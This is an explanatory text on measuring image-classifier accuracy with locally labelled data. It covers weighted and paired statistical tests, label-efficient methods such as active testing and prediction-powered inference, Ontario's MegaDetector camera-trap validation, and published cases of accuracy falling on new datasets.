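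The sample now heavily overrepresents wetland pictures, so the developer has to weight each stratum's accuracy by its share of the population. If the model is right on 80% of the wetland sample and 96% of the rest, the unweighted accuracy is 88%, but the correct estimate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 96% = 94.4%. Its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a simple random sample of 500, so the extra examples of the rare species make the overall estimate slightly less precise.

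For sensitivity, the weights apply to individual images. Each labelled picture from the wetland stands for 1,000/250 = 4 pictures, and each one from elsewhere stands for 9,000/250 = 36. If the sample's only pictures of the species are 25 from the wetland, and the model finds 22 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 88%. If the sample also includes one picture of the species from outside the wetland, and the model misses it, the estimate falls to (22 × 4)/(25 × 4 + 36), or 65%. When one image can change the estimate this much, the developer needs more labels from outside the wetland before relying on it.

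### Two models on the same images

A developer choosing between two models should run both on the same images and compare them image by image. Suppose model A is right on 900 of 1,000 images and model B on 880:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 850 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

Only the 80 images on which exactly one model is right can show which is better. If the models were equally accurate, each would be the right one on about half of these. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split with

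(b − c)²/(b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of images that only A and only B got right. Here the value is 20²/80 = 5.0, above the 3.84 that chance exceeds one time in twenty. The 95% interval for A's lead is about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. If the two scores had come from separate samples of 1,000 images, a difference of two points could easily have been luck, because one sample might have been harder than the other.

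The developer needs the saved prediction for every image, because this test can't be calculated from the overall scores alone. If A alone had been right on 120 images and B alone on 100, the lead would again have been 20 images, but the statistic would have been only 1.8. If b + c is below about 25, the developer should use an exact binomial test instead of the formula. McNemar's test also assumes independent images, so for grouped data the developer should bootstrap whole groups instead.

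### A threshold needs its own data

Developers often use locally labelled images to set the threshold, but they cannot then use the same images to measure how well it works. Suppose a developer has 40 positive images and wants to catch 95% of positives. They set the threshold so that exactly 38 of the 40 score high enough. The sensitivity on those images will be 95% even if the model is poor.

If no two scores are equal, the expected sensitivity on new positives from the same population is 38/41, or 92.7%. About one time in twenty, a threshold chosen this way will catch fewer than 85% of new positives. The developer fitted the threshold to the two lowest-scoring images in a small sample, and another sample would have different ones. A fair measurement needs a second labelled sample, from different sites or patients if the images come in groups.

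### Choosing which images to label

Labels can be expensive when they need a specialist, and two families of methods aim to get the same precision from fewer labels. Active testing concentrates the labels on images that are likely to affect the result. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) starts with a pool of N unlabelled images and enough money to label M of them. A second model, the surrogate, estimates how likely the tested model is to be wrong on each image. A program then draws the next image to label at random, giving a higher chance to images where an error is more likely.

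A plain average over these images would make the model look worse than it is, because the selection favours hard cases. Each result therefore gets a weight. If the program drew the m-th image with probability q, its weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ),

and the estimated loss is the mean of weight times loss. When all remaining images have the same chance, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Take 10,000 images and 500 labels. If the first image had four times the ordinary chance, its weight is about 0.29, and with half the ordinary chance it would be about 1.95. The weights make the estimate correct on average even if the surrogate is poor. A poor surrogate makes the estimate vary more, however, because an unexpected error on an image with a small chance of selection gets a very large weight. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum chance for every image to limit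 this.

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of small pictures, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, it needed about half as many. The surrogates in these experiments were groups of networks trained on the tested model's own training data, which a developer who downloads a model usually lacks. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the downloaded model's own uncertainty instead, because it doesn't show which images the model gets confidently wrong. In one of their experiments, with a network trained on only 250 images, this method did worse than random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate in that experiment because it made different mistakes from the network.

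A later paper, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), compared several methods over 1,000 trials with 500 labels each. Random sampling beat the 2021 method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. The paper's own method also uses a rough label for every image from another model. It subtracts the part of the loss that these rough labels predict and applies the weights to the remainder. This was more precise than random sampling in nearly all comparisons, though one setting did only about as well on Tiny-ImageNet. The image experiments measured cross-entropy, which depends on the model's predicted probabilities, so the size of the gain may differ for accuracy.

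The method also provides confidence intervals, which Ashouritaklimi and colleagues say earlier work on active testing largely neglected. An exception is *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), whose method uses less computation to choose the images or questions and estimates its own error during testing. But according to Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, its intervals have no theoretical guarantee because they treat actively chosen cases as independent.

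A simpler variant divides the data into strata and uses a classical rule, Neyman allocation, to decide how many examples to label in each. The number is proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of the results within it, so few labels go to strata where the model is nearly always right. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses one model to approximate this rule for another. On MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of exam questions, 144 labels chosen this way gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random.

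### Correcting machine labels with human ones

The other way to reduce human labelling is to have a second model label everything and have people measure its errors. Machine labels alone can be badly misleading. Suppose several two-class models are right wherever the labelling model is right, and also on some images it gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that ranking these models by the machine labels exactly reverses their true order, because every correct answer on an image the labelling model got wrong counts as an error.

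Prediction-powered inference keeps the machine labels and subtracts their bias. For each image, let f be 1 if the tested model agrees with the machine label and 0 if it does not, and let y be the same for the human label. With N images that have only machine labels and n randomly chosen images that have both, the estimated accuracy is

(mean of f over the N images) + (mean of y − f over the n images).

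Suppose the model's accuracy is 88% when measured against machine labels on 10,000 images. On 500 further images, it is 87% against machine labels and 91% against human labels. The machine labels understate the accuracy by four points, so the estimate is 92%. This estimate is correct on average even if the machine labels are poor, because the second term measures their bias. A common refinement, PPI++, multiplies the machine-label terms by a factor λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels.

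Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for the savings. If r is the correlation between y and f, and the machine-labelled pool is very large, the number of human labels needed falls by a share of about r². The correlation follows from the formula

r² = Cov(y, f)² / (Var(y) Var(f)),

and a developer can work it out from guesses about the machine labels. Take a model with a true accuracy of 90%. Suppose the machine labels confirm 95% of its right answers and expose 80% of its wrong ones. Then r² is about 0.46, and 270 human labels do the work of 500. If the second model shares half of the tested model's mistakes, so that it exposes only 50% of the wrong answers, r² drops to 0.21 and the developer needs about 395. A second network trained on similar data is likely to share mistakes, and is then less useful than its own accuracy suggests.

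Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings. If the labelling model is no more accurate than the tested one, no method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels, however many machine labels are available. Suppose the tested model is right on 95% of images in a two-class task and the labelling model on 90%, with independent errors. About two-thirds of their disagreements are then errors by the labelling model, so a disagreement gives little information about the tested model. In experiments with language models, savings above one half were rare and occurred only when the best models were used to grade much weaker ones. The limit is less of an obstacle for a developer who wants to check a small, fast image model and can run a larger, better one on the test images. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) reports such a test for an image classifier, with 1,000 labelled and 50,000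 unlabelled images. Producing the machine labels took nearly all the computing time, and the estimate itself took milliseconds.

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC need a different formula because they are not simple averages over all images. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, supply one. They calculate the metric from the human labels, then from the machine labels on the same images, and finally from the machine labels on all images:

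estimate = human version + ω × (machine version on all images − machine version on the human-labelled images).

The factor ω has a similar role to λ. If the human-labelled images happen to be easy, the two machine versions will differ, and the formula corrects for the difference.

Their example uses data on red and white wines and measures how well density alone identifies the reds. About a fifth to a third of the wines had labels. The standard errors fell by about half:

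| Metric | Labelled wines only | With machine labels | All wines labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| False positive rate (1 − specificity) | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| AUC | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Halving a standard error normally takes four times as many labels. But the example is close to a best case, because the model that supplied the machine labels had an AUC of 0.996. A developer with access to such a model would have little reason to test a weaker one unless the better one was too slow or expensive to use.

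The gain disappears when the human and machine versions of the metric vary independently from one sample to the next. In simulations by Zou and colleagues, machine labels that were pure noise did not help with AUC. They still helped somewhat with sensitivity and specificity, because even with noise labels you can tell whether the labelled sample contains unusually many high-scoring cases.

The gain can also disappear if the machine labels come from the model being tested. Zou and colleagues show that such labels can still improve estimates of sensitivity, specificity and AUC, but never of mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and truth. The model's error against its own predictions is zero on every case, so the correction is always zero. Plain accuracy has the same problem when the model's predicted classes serve as the labels, because every prediction then matches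 its label.

With few human labels, the machine labels can make the estimate worse. The theory behind PPI++ guarantees that it does at least as well as human labels alone, but only for large samples. The developer has to estimate λ from the same few human labels, and the error in λ adds to the error of the result. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. Accuracy data are not normal, but they find similar behaviour for other distributions.

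They also found that the usual intervals are too narrow when the same labels are used to set λ and calculate the estimate. On data from the protein model AlphaFold, with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. The remedy is to split the labels in half, set λ on one half and calculate the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This raises the required correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 for 20 labels.

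*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a test for developers who only need to know whether the model meets a fixed requirement. The test adjusts how much it relies on the machine labels as it gathers evidence of their quality, and falls back on the human labels if the machine labels prove too inaccurate.

All of these methods need human labels on a random part of the pool, or on a part selected with known probabilities that the developer can correct for. The second model must not have been trained on the human-labelled test images. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that such training would make the model's errors on those images look too small and the intervals too narrow. The sample-size formulas of Chen and colleagues also assume independent cases, so they overstate the precision for bursts of frames from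 a few cameras. In that situation, labelling images from more cameras will often help more than adding machine labels.

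## A local test in full: an animal detector on Ontario's forest cameras

MegaDetector is a free model that finds animals, people and vehicles in images from camera traps, which take pictures when something warm moves in front of them. The model draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1, but it does not name the species. Biologists use it mainly to discard empty images. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes this as the standard first stage of automated review, before a second model identifies the animals. The second model therefore cannot identify any animal that MegaDetector misses.

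MegaDetector's original developers tell readers of their user guide not to believe any accuracy figure until they have tried the model on their own images. They list outside evaluations in which recall (another name for sensitivity) ranged from 63% to 99%, though these evaluations used different versions and thresholds. Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *MegaDetector* guide, which covers the separately developed version 6, advises users with unusual data to label a small sample and measure recall first.

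### Why Ontario ran a test, and on which images

Ontario's Ministry of Natural Resources monitors mammals with camera traps across the province's managed forests. In a typical year the cameras took about 657,000 images, and staff spent about 750 hours reviewing them. In *Streamlining camera trap image workflows with MegaDetector©*, Martin and DeWitt (2025) tested whether MegaDetector version 5a could remove empty images before staff saw them. The model's makers had trained it on millions of images from several continents, but only about 10,000 came from eastern North America, so Ontario's forests could differ from most of the training data in vegetation and light.

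The test needed no new labels because staff had already examined every image from the summers of 2013 to 2018. Martin and DeWitt chose seven camera sets in which between 1% and 90% of the images were occupied, since the time saved depends on how many are empty. These sets contained no moose and fewer than ten images of the weasel family, so the researchers added three sets with more of these animals. They also dropped 124 images that were too foggy or blurred to tell whether an animal was present. That left 193,226 images, 12,530 of them occupied. A laptop ran the model on all the images in 12.5 hours.

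Martin and DeWitt counted an image as occupied if it showed a person, a vehicle or a target species, mostly medium and large mammals. They counted 2,120 images of other wildlife as empty, so a box around a songbird was a false alarm, even though the model's makers had trained it to find animals of any kind. This is a small case of concept shift, because the correct label for an image depends on who is using the model.

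### Scoring images instead of boxes

Martin and DeWitt first treated each box as a separate case and found an AUC of 0.82 for the whole collection. The AUC for individual cameras ranged from 0.58 at Northshore to 0.91 at Bennett Lake. Northshore's AUC was low partly because the model gave high scores to many rodents and songbirds.

Keeping only the highest-scoring box in each image raised the overall AUC from 0.82 to 0.97. If an image has one box around a deer, with a score of 0.95, and another around a stump, with a score of 0.05, counting each box as a separate case makes the stump a positive with a very low score, even though the model has detected the deer. An empty image could also count many times. One had 19 boxes, with scores from 0.005 to 0.22. The model's output was the same in both calculations, but using one box per image matched the ministry's question of whether an image contained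 a target at all. The results for single cameras count every box separately, so they are comparable with 0.82 and not with 0.97.

### Keeping images near a predicted animal

The most cautious option was to discard only images in which the model detected nothing, even at its lowest score of 0.005. This would have removed 38% of the images and missed 179 occupied ones, or 1.4%. On its own, a threshold of 0.67 would have removed far more empty images but missed 1,742 occupied ones, or about 14%.

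Martin and DeWitt reduced this loss by using the time each image was taken. An animal often stays near a camera for several minutes and appears clearly in only some of the frames. They discarded an image only if its top score was below the threshold and no image within 15 minutes of it scored above the threshold. If a deer scores 0.9 at 2:00 and 0.3 at 2:10, when it is half behind a tree, the rule keeps both images.

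With this rule, the 0.67 threshold removed 160,395 images (83%) and missed 104 occupied ones (0.8% of all occupied images). Martin and DeWitt estimate that staff would have needed 14 hours instead of 80 to review the collection. The 104 images came from 23 events, each a visit by the same animal or group. For a study of where a species lives, losing a whole event is more serious than losing a few frames of an animal that appears clearly in other frames.

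The results varied widely between cameras:

| Camera | Images | Occupied | Removed | Occupied images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downer Lake | 54,865 | 936 | 82% | 5 (0.5%) |
| Cow River | 44,659 | 5,947 | 77% | 3 (0.1%) |
| Bennett Lake | 34,815 | 264 | 95% | 5 (1.9%) |
| Tunnel Lake | 25,880 | 883 | 87% | 10 (1.1%) |
| Scalp Creek Road | 25,542 | 130 | 96% | 3 (2.3%) |
| Lawagamau Lake | 1,527 | 1,170 | 11% | 5 (0.4%) |
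| Lawgrave Lake | 624 | 557 | 2% | 0 |
| Barrett | 1,674 | 1,231 | 9% | 56 (4.5%) |
| Northshore | 2,820 | 866 | 6% | 2 (0.2%) |
| Valere Lake | 820 | 546 | 7% | 15 (2.7%) |

Nearly all of the savings came from the five cameras with the largest image sets. At the other five, the model removed only 577 of 7,465 images, so it would have saved little time there. The low overall miss rate depends heavily on Cow River, which supplied almost half of the occupied images and only three of the misses. Without that camera, the miss rate would have been 1.5%.

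More than half of the occupied images showed snowshoe hares, and the model missed only 0.4% of these. It missed 3.5% of the images of white-tailed deer (8 of 227) and 2.7% of the images of fishers, a large member of the weasel family (13 of 479). All of the missed deer and fisher images came from Barrett, so the test cannot show whether these species are hard to detect in general or only at that camera. The cameras take five images each time something triggers them, so the eight missed deer images could come from as few as two triggers.

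The model missed 45 (32%) of the 140 images that staff had labelled "unknown mammal". Staff often used this label for small or partly hidden animals, so a high miss rate is not surprising. But some of these animals may have belonged to the species the ministry wants to count. Thirty of the 45 missed images were from Barrett. If all 30 showed fishers, the miss rate for fishers would be 8.4% instead of 2.7%.

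The model missed none of the 96 moose images and none of the 25 lynx images. By the rule of three, its true miss rate for lynx could still be around 12%, even if the lynx images were independent.

### Why summer needed 0.67 and winter 0.16

Martin and DeWitt also ran a preliminary test on 21,039 images with snow cover from 12 cameras installed after the summer programme ended. To reach the same sensitivity of 0.86 before applying the 15-minute rule, they needed a threshold of 0.16 this time. With the rule, the model removed 50% of the images and missed 19 of 3,756 occupied ones, or 0.5%.

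At that sensitivity, 14% of the occupied images score below the threshold. That threshold was 0.67 in summer but 0.16 in winter, so many more animals must have received low scores in winter. Snow probably contributed, since it changes the background and hides parts of animals. But the cameras also differed between seasons, and the mix of species may have differed as well, so the test does not isolate the effect of the season.

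If staff used the summer threshold in winter, the model would also reject every occupied image with a score between 0.16 and 0.67. The 15-minute rule would recover fewer of them because fewer images would score high enough to mark an event. Using the winter threshold of about 0.16 in summer would be less harmful. The model would have removed about 40% of the images instead of 83%, and missed roughly 20 occupied ones instead of 104. Staff will notice if a threshold is too low because they will have more images to review, but they won't notice the animals missed when it is too high because nobody looks at the removed images.

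The right threshold also depends on the model version and the rest of the workflow. The MegaDetector user guide warns against using version 4 thresholds with version 5 because their scores have very different ranges. For version 6, Microsoft AI for Good Lab suggests 0.15 to 0.3 for animals. Someone who copied Ontario's 0.67 without the 15-minute rule could expect to miss about one occupied image in seven, even on the ministry's own summer images. Other users can instead copy the procedure by deciding what sensitivity they need, then finding the threshold that achieves it on their own labelled images.

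Sometimes no reasonable threshold is good enough. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images*, cite an earlier test in Arctic Alaska in which MegaDetector missed 75% of the animal images at a threshold of 0.75 and still 69% at 0.25. In most of the images missed at 0.75, the animals must have had scores below 0.25 or no box at all.

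A small change in threshold can also change a wildlife study's conclusions. *Confidence Thresholds* compares estimates of population size from automated species labels with an estimate of 142 from manually reviewed images. A threshold of 0.75 gave 148, but 0.8 gave only 117. The close match at 0.75 may have been partly luck, because the number of animal observations used for that estimate was far from the verified number.

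### How the design could change the result

Martin and DeWitt chose the ten camera sets for their variety, which helped them find weaknesses but makes the averages hard to apply to the whole camera network. Five of the sets had more than 25,000 images each, while the median camera took 1,233 in a summer. The overall miss rate also depends on the choice of sets. In the first seven, the model missed 31 of 9,887 occupied images, or 0.3%. Adding three sets for moose and the weasel family raised the rate to 0.8%. A random sample of cameras could have given a higher or lower rate, and only such a sample would support an estimate for the whole camera network.

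They also assumed that the staff's labels were correct. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) reports that some public collections give every frame in a burst the same species label, even if the animal appears in only one or two of them. These errors make a detector seem to miss animals that are not there. Ontario's staff checked individual images, so they were less likely to make this mistake, but they may have overlooked some animals among tens of thousands of empty frames. If staff overlooked an animal, the test wrongly counted a false alarm when the model found it and recorded no error when the model missed it too.

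Even a very low rate of such mistakes would matter because so many images were discarded. If one in a thousand of the discarded images that staff had labelled as empty did show a target animal, that would add about 160 misses to the 104 and raise the miss rate from 0.8% to 2.1%. The 124 unclear images that Martin and DeWitt dropped could have a similar effect. If all of them showed animals and the model missed every one, the miss rate would be 1.8%.

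Choosing the threshold and measuring its performance on the same images probably made the result look slightly better than it would be on new ones. Martin and DeWitt calculated the savings and losses at many thresholds and then recommended 0.67, just before the losses began to rise quickly. At 0.69, the number of missed images would have risen from 104 to 134. A few events with similar scores can cause a jump like this, and in another collection it would happen at a different threshold. They could have checked for this problem by choosing the threshold on nine cameras, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this until each camera had been the test camera once.

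The last problem is that images from the same event or camera are correlated. If all 12,530 occupied images were independent, the 95% interval for the miss rate would be about 0.7% to 1.0%. But more than half of the misses came from one camera. If we instead treat each camera as a single unit, the standard error calculated from the table is about 0.56 percentage points, seven times the 0.08 for independent images. A rough 95% interval is then zero to about 2%, and ten cameras are too few for a precise one.

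Despite these weaknesses, the model clearly can remove most of the images from cameras that take tens of thousands of empty ones, because it did so at all five such sites in the test. The other main result, that it misses less than 1% of occupied images, is much less certain.

Martin and DeWitt recommend that staff keep inspecting a sample of the discarded images. A random sample would be inefficient, since only about one discarded image in 1,500 contained an animal. They suggest dividing the discarded images by score and checking more of those just below the threshold. Their figures support this, since raising the threshold from 0.49 to 0.67 discarded another 19,715 images, and about one in 460 of these contained an animal.

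### Finding animals and naming them on four continents

In *An evaluation of platforms for processing camera-trap data using artificial intelligence*, Vélez, McShea and colleagues (2022) tested several models on images from Africa, Asia, North America and South America that the models had not trained on. MegaDetector, then in version 4.1, was generally good at separating animals from empty images. At a threshold of 0.65, it had 93% recall and 98% precision in the Colombian Orinoquía, 93% recall and 82% precision in the Kgalagadi in southern Africa, and 78% recall and 99% precision in the Asian collection. These scores are not strictly comparable because they scored single images from Colombia but whole sequences from the other two places. Another model for finding empty images, from the software package MLWIC2, had a precision of 81% in Colombia but only 38% in the Kgalagadi.

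Naming the species was harder. The three platforms that attempted it usually had a recall below 70%, although precision was above 90% for some species. For those species, a biologist could trust most of the labels but would have to look for images the model had missed. Results were often better for broader groups. In the Montana collection, for example, the Conservation AI platform reached an F1 score of 95% for mammals as a class. Vélez and colleagues conclude that most users will still need to review the predictions, but can save time by using them to sort images into groups first. The platforms have changed since 2022, so these figures don't show how accurate their current models are.

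## What happens to accuracy on a new dataset

Ontario's test of MegaDetector was an external validation, a test of a fixed model on data from a place, device, population or period that its makers did not use to build it. Researchers have run such tests on many other image models, and accuracy usually fell, sometimes by a point or two and sometimes so far that the model was no longer useful. The published cases give developers an idea of how large the drop can be and which causes to check for.

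### Early experiments

Accuracy can fall on a new dataset even when researchers try to reproduce the original one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the steps used for the first. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, asked paid workers to check them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new set, by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

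Sampling error could explain only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder to classify. When they used only the easiest pictures they had collected, accuracy was almost as high as on the original test images.

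Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how Recht and colleagues had matched new pictures to old ones. They had used the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its class. When only a few workers judge each picture, an ambiguous picture can get a high share by luck, and this happens more often in a collection with many ambiguous pictures. Two sets with the same measured shares can therefore differ in difficulty. Correcting for this bias accounted for all but 3.6 of the original 11.7 points.

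In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) deliberately changed the location while keeping the region and the species the same. They trained a network on pictures taken on even-numbered days by ten camera traps in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same cameras and on pictures from nine other cameras. The network misidentified 19% of the animal pictures at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar, so it probably did not cause the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double. *Terra Incognita* has since become a standard dataset, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs it with pictures from the Serengeti to test a change of continent.

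In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The other two comparisons are weak evidence that performance held, because both used the Indiana images, which included only 39 pneumonia cases, so a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

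The WILDS benchmark later collected real changes of this kind into standard tests. It includes animal photos from cameras not used in training, satellite images from later years, and tissue samples from a new hospital.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues, 2026) used one public collection, APTOS, to train a network that grades retinal damage caused by diabetes, and another, Messidor-2, to test it. *NeuroPlast* (Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) tested a skin-lesion model from Vienna on data from Barcelona, and a pneumonia model from Guangzhou on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) applied three models from Duke University to mammograms from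 Emory University. The table's examples of performance that held or rose are two studies from *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), a review about a cancer of the eye.

| Source | Task | Test size: source; new | Result on source data | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boumeshed and colleagues | Retinopathy that needs referral | 366; 1,744 images | Sensitivity 92.7%, AUC 0.984 | Sensitivity 35.0%, AUC 0.795 |
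| Vaussenat and colleagues | Skin lesions | 10,015 images; not listed | Accuracy 81.7%, melanoma sensitivity 45.2% | Accuracy 65.2%, melanoma sensitivity 18.6% |
| Vaussenat and colleagues | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 5,856 images; not listed | Accuracy 97.9%, AUC 0.996 | Accuracy 79.5%, sensitivity 99.4%, specificity 59.4%, AUC 0.949 |
| Moffett and colleagues | Malignant breast masses, three models | 78; 103 images | AUC 0.84, 0.88, 0.88 | AUC 0.74, 0.69, 0.80 |
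| Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues | Eye moles that will become melanoma | 2,870 patients in all | AUC 0.864 | AUC 0.931 |
| Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues | Small eye melanomas | 86; 53 images | AUC 0.88, sensitivity 100% | AUC 0.88, sensitivity 80% |

The skin model already missed more than half of the melanomas in its original dataset, and it missed more than four in five in the Barcelona dataset. The change of dataset caused only part of the drop in accuracy. When Vaussenat and colleagues kept pictures of the same lesion from appearing in both the training and the test data, accuracy on the original dataset fell from 81.7% to 79.5%.

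The pneumonia model's accuracy fell partly because the mix of cases changed. About three-quarters of the Guangzhou images showed pneumonia, but only about half of the new images did, judging from the model's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy on them. With the original mix, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an accuracy of 0.75 × 99.4% + 0.25 × 59.4% = 89.4%. The comparison also reflects other differences between the datasets, since the Guangzhou patients were children and the new positive cases were all viral pneumonia. The 97.9% is slightly inflated because Vaussenat and colleagues adjusted the training schedule after seeing earlier runs fail on the same dataset.

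The AUC of the three breast-mass models fell by 0.12 on average. The 95% confidence intervals for Duke and Emory overlap for each model, so sampling error may explain part of the drop. The three declines are weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the models were trained on the same images and tested on the same two datasets.

A model's AUC may rise on new data because the second centre's cases are easier to tell apart, not because the model has improved. The model for eye moles is a set of decision trees, not a neural network. The eye melanoma model had the same AUC at both sites, but its sensitivity fell by 20 points on the new set. That set had only 53 images and even fewer melanomas, so a few missed melanomas could account for the drop.

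Pre-training on a large, general image collection does not prevent such losses. The retinopathy grader, the breast-mass models and the 2018 animal classifier all started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Much larger specialised models now exist, such as RETFound, which was trained on millions of retinal images. Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues list an AUC of 0.90 for a version that separates eye melanomas from moles, but it was measured on held-out patients from the same collection, so it does not show how well the model would do at another clinic.

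Reviews give a better idea of the typical drop than striking single cases. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found a median loss of only about 0.03 in AUC across six studies. The AUC of one model for COVID-19 on chest scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90. A neck-fracture detector kept its sensitivity (85% and 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older patients. They also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The newer review is small. It is also not entirely reliable, since its table mislabels a model for scans of the area behind the nose as a prostate cancer detector.

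Both reviews could cover only models with published external test results. Suleman and colleagues screened 318 abstracts and excluded 211 because the studies had no external validation. The missing results could bias the average in either direction, because a team may leave a bad result unpublished or write a paper about a dramatic failure.

Even on the same pair of datasets, one model's drop in accuracy may not predict another's. Boumeshed and colleagues compare their grader with an earlier one that was also trained on APTOS and tested on the same 1,744 Messidor-2 images. Both were scored with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between predicted and correct grades and counts large mistakes more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would give. The earlier grader fell from 0.896 to 0.642, and the new one from 0.873 to 0.455. The earlier one had extra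 components and adjusted thresholds, but it would have been hard to predict from its APTOS score that it would do so much better on Messidor-2.

### Equipment, patients and labels

When a model moves to another institution, many things usually change at once. Moffett and colleagues listed the differences between their two sites. At Duke, GE machines took 63 of the 78 test images, and Hologic machines took the rest. At Emory, Hologic machines took all 103, and proprietary software then adjusted the brightness and contrast. Emory's patients were younger, and 26% of its images showed malignant masses, compared with 46% at Duke. The 516 training images were probably also too few to include every form a tumour can take.

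The edge labels also differed between the sites. The models predict whether the edge of a mass is smooth, blurred or spiky, and use this to predict whether the mass is malignant. One radiologist labelled the edges in the Duke training and test images, whereas several labelled those at Emory, and radiologists often disagree about edges. The malignancy labels came from biopsies at both sites. For the main model, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.63 on edges but only from 0.84 to 0.74 on malignancy. A change in labelling rules could explain the larger drop on edges, though edges may also be harder to recognise in new images.

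Images from a new region may also contain classes that the model was not trained on. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) cite unfamiliar species and new backgrounds as reasons why the accuracy of animal classifiers can collapse. A classifier that has no output for a species will misclassify every picture of it, however clear.

Accuracy sometimes drops because the new dataset contains more images that would be hard to classify in any dataset. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a score for how easily a network confuses it with other classes. Error rates rise with the score. The new datasets had a larger share of high-scoring images, which was a major source of the lost accuracy.

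Boumeshed and colleagues measured the effect of preprocessing by changing it alone and leaving their model's weights fixed. Their grader takes images with enhanced contrast. When they skipped the enhancement on Messidor-2, the kappa fell from 0.455 to 0.326. Swapping red and blue lowered it from 0.455 to 0.074 on Messidor-2 and from 0.873 to 0.700 on APTOS. A setup error can therefore look like a failure to generalise, and may do more damage on new data than on the maker's test set.

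### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source data but does not reliably predict it in other data. If most training photographs of cows show pastures, a network can do well by recognising grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona describe a commercial system that identified cows on an alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds and clinical habits among the shortcuts that other studies have found.

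In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network could improve its score by using the source hospital as a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A separate network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia on the combined data.

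Within those two hospitals, using this information is correct. Suppose the lungs in an X-ray have an appearance that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia before looking at the X-ray are 34.2 to 65.8, so the probability after looking is about 68%. At NIH, the odds before looking are 1.2 to 98.8, so the probability after looking is about 5%. A network that recognises the hospital can make this adjustment and rank the combined images better. The marks that identify these two hospitals don't indicate how common pneumonia is at a third.

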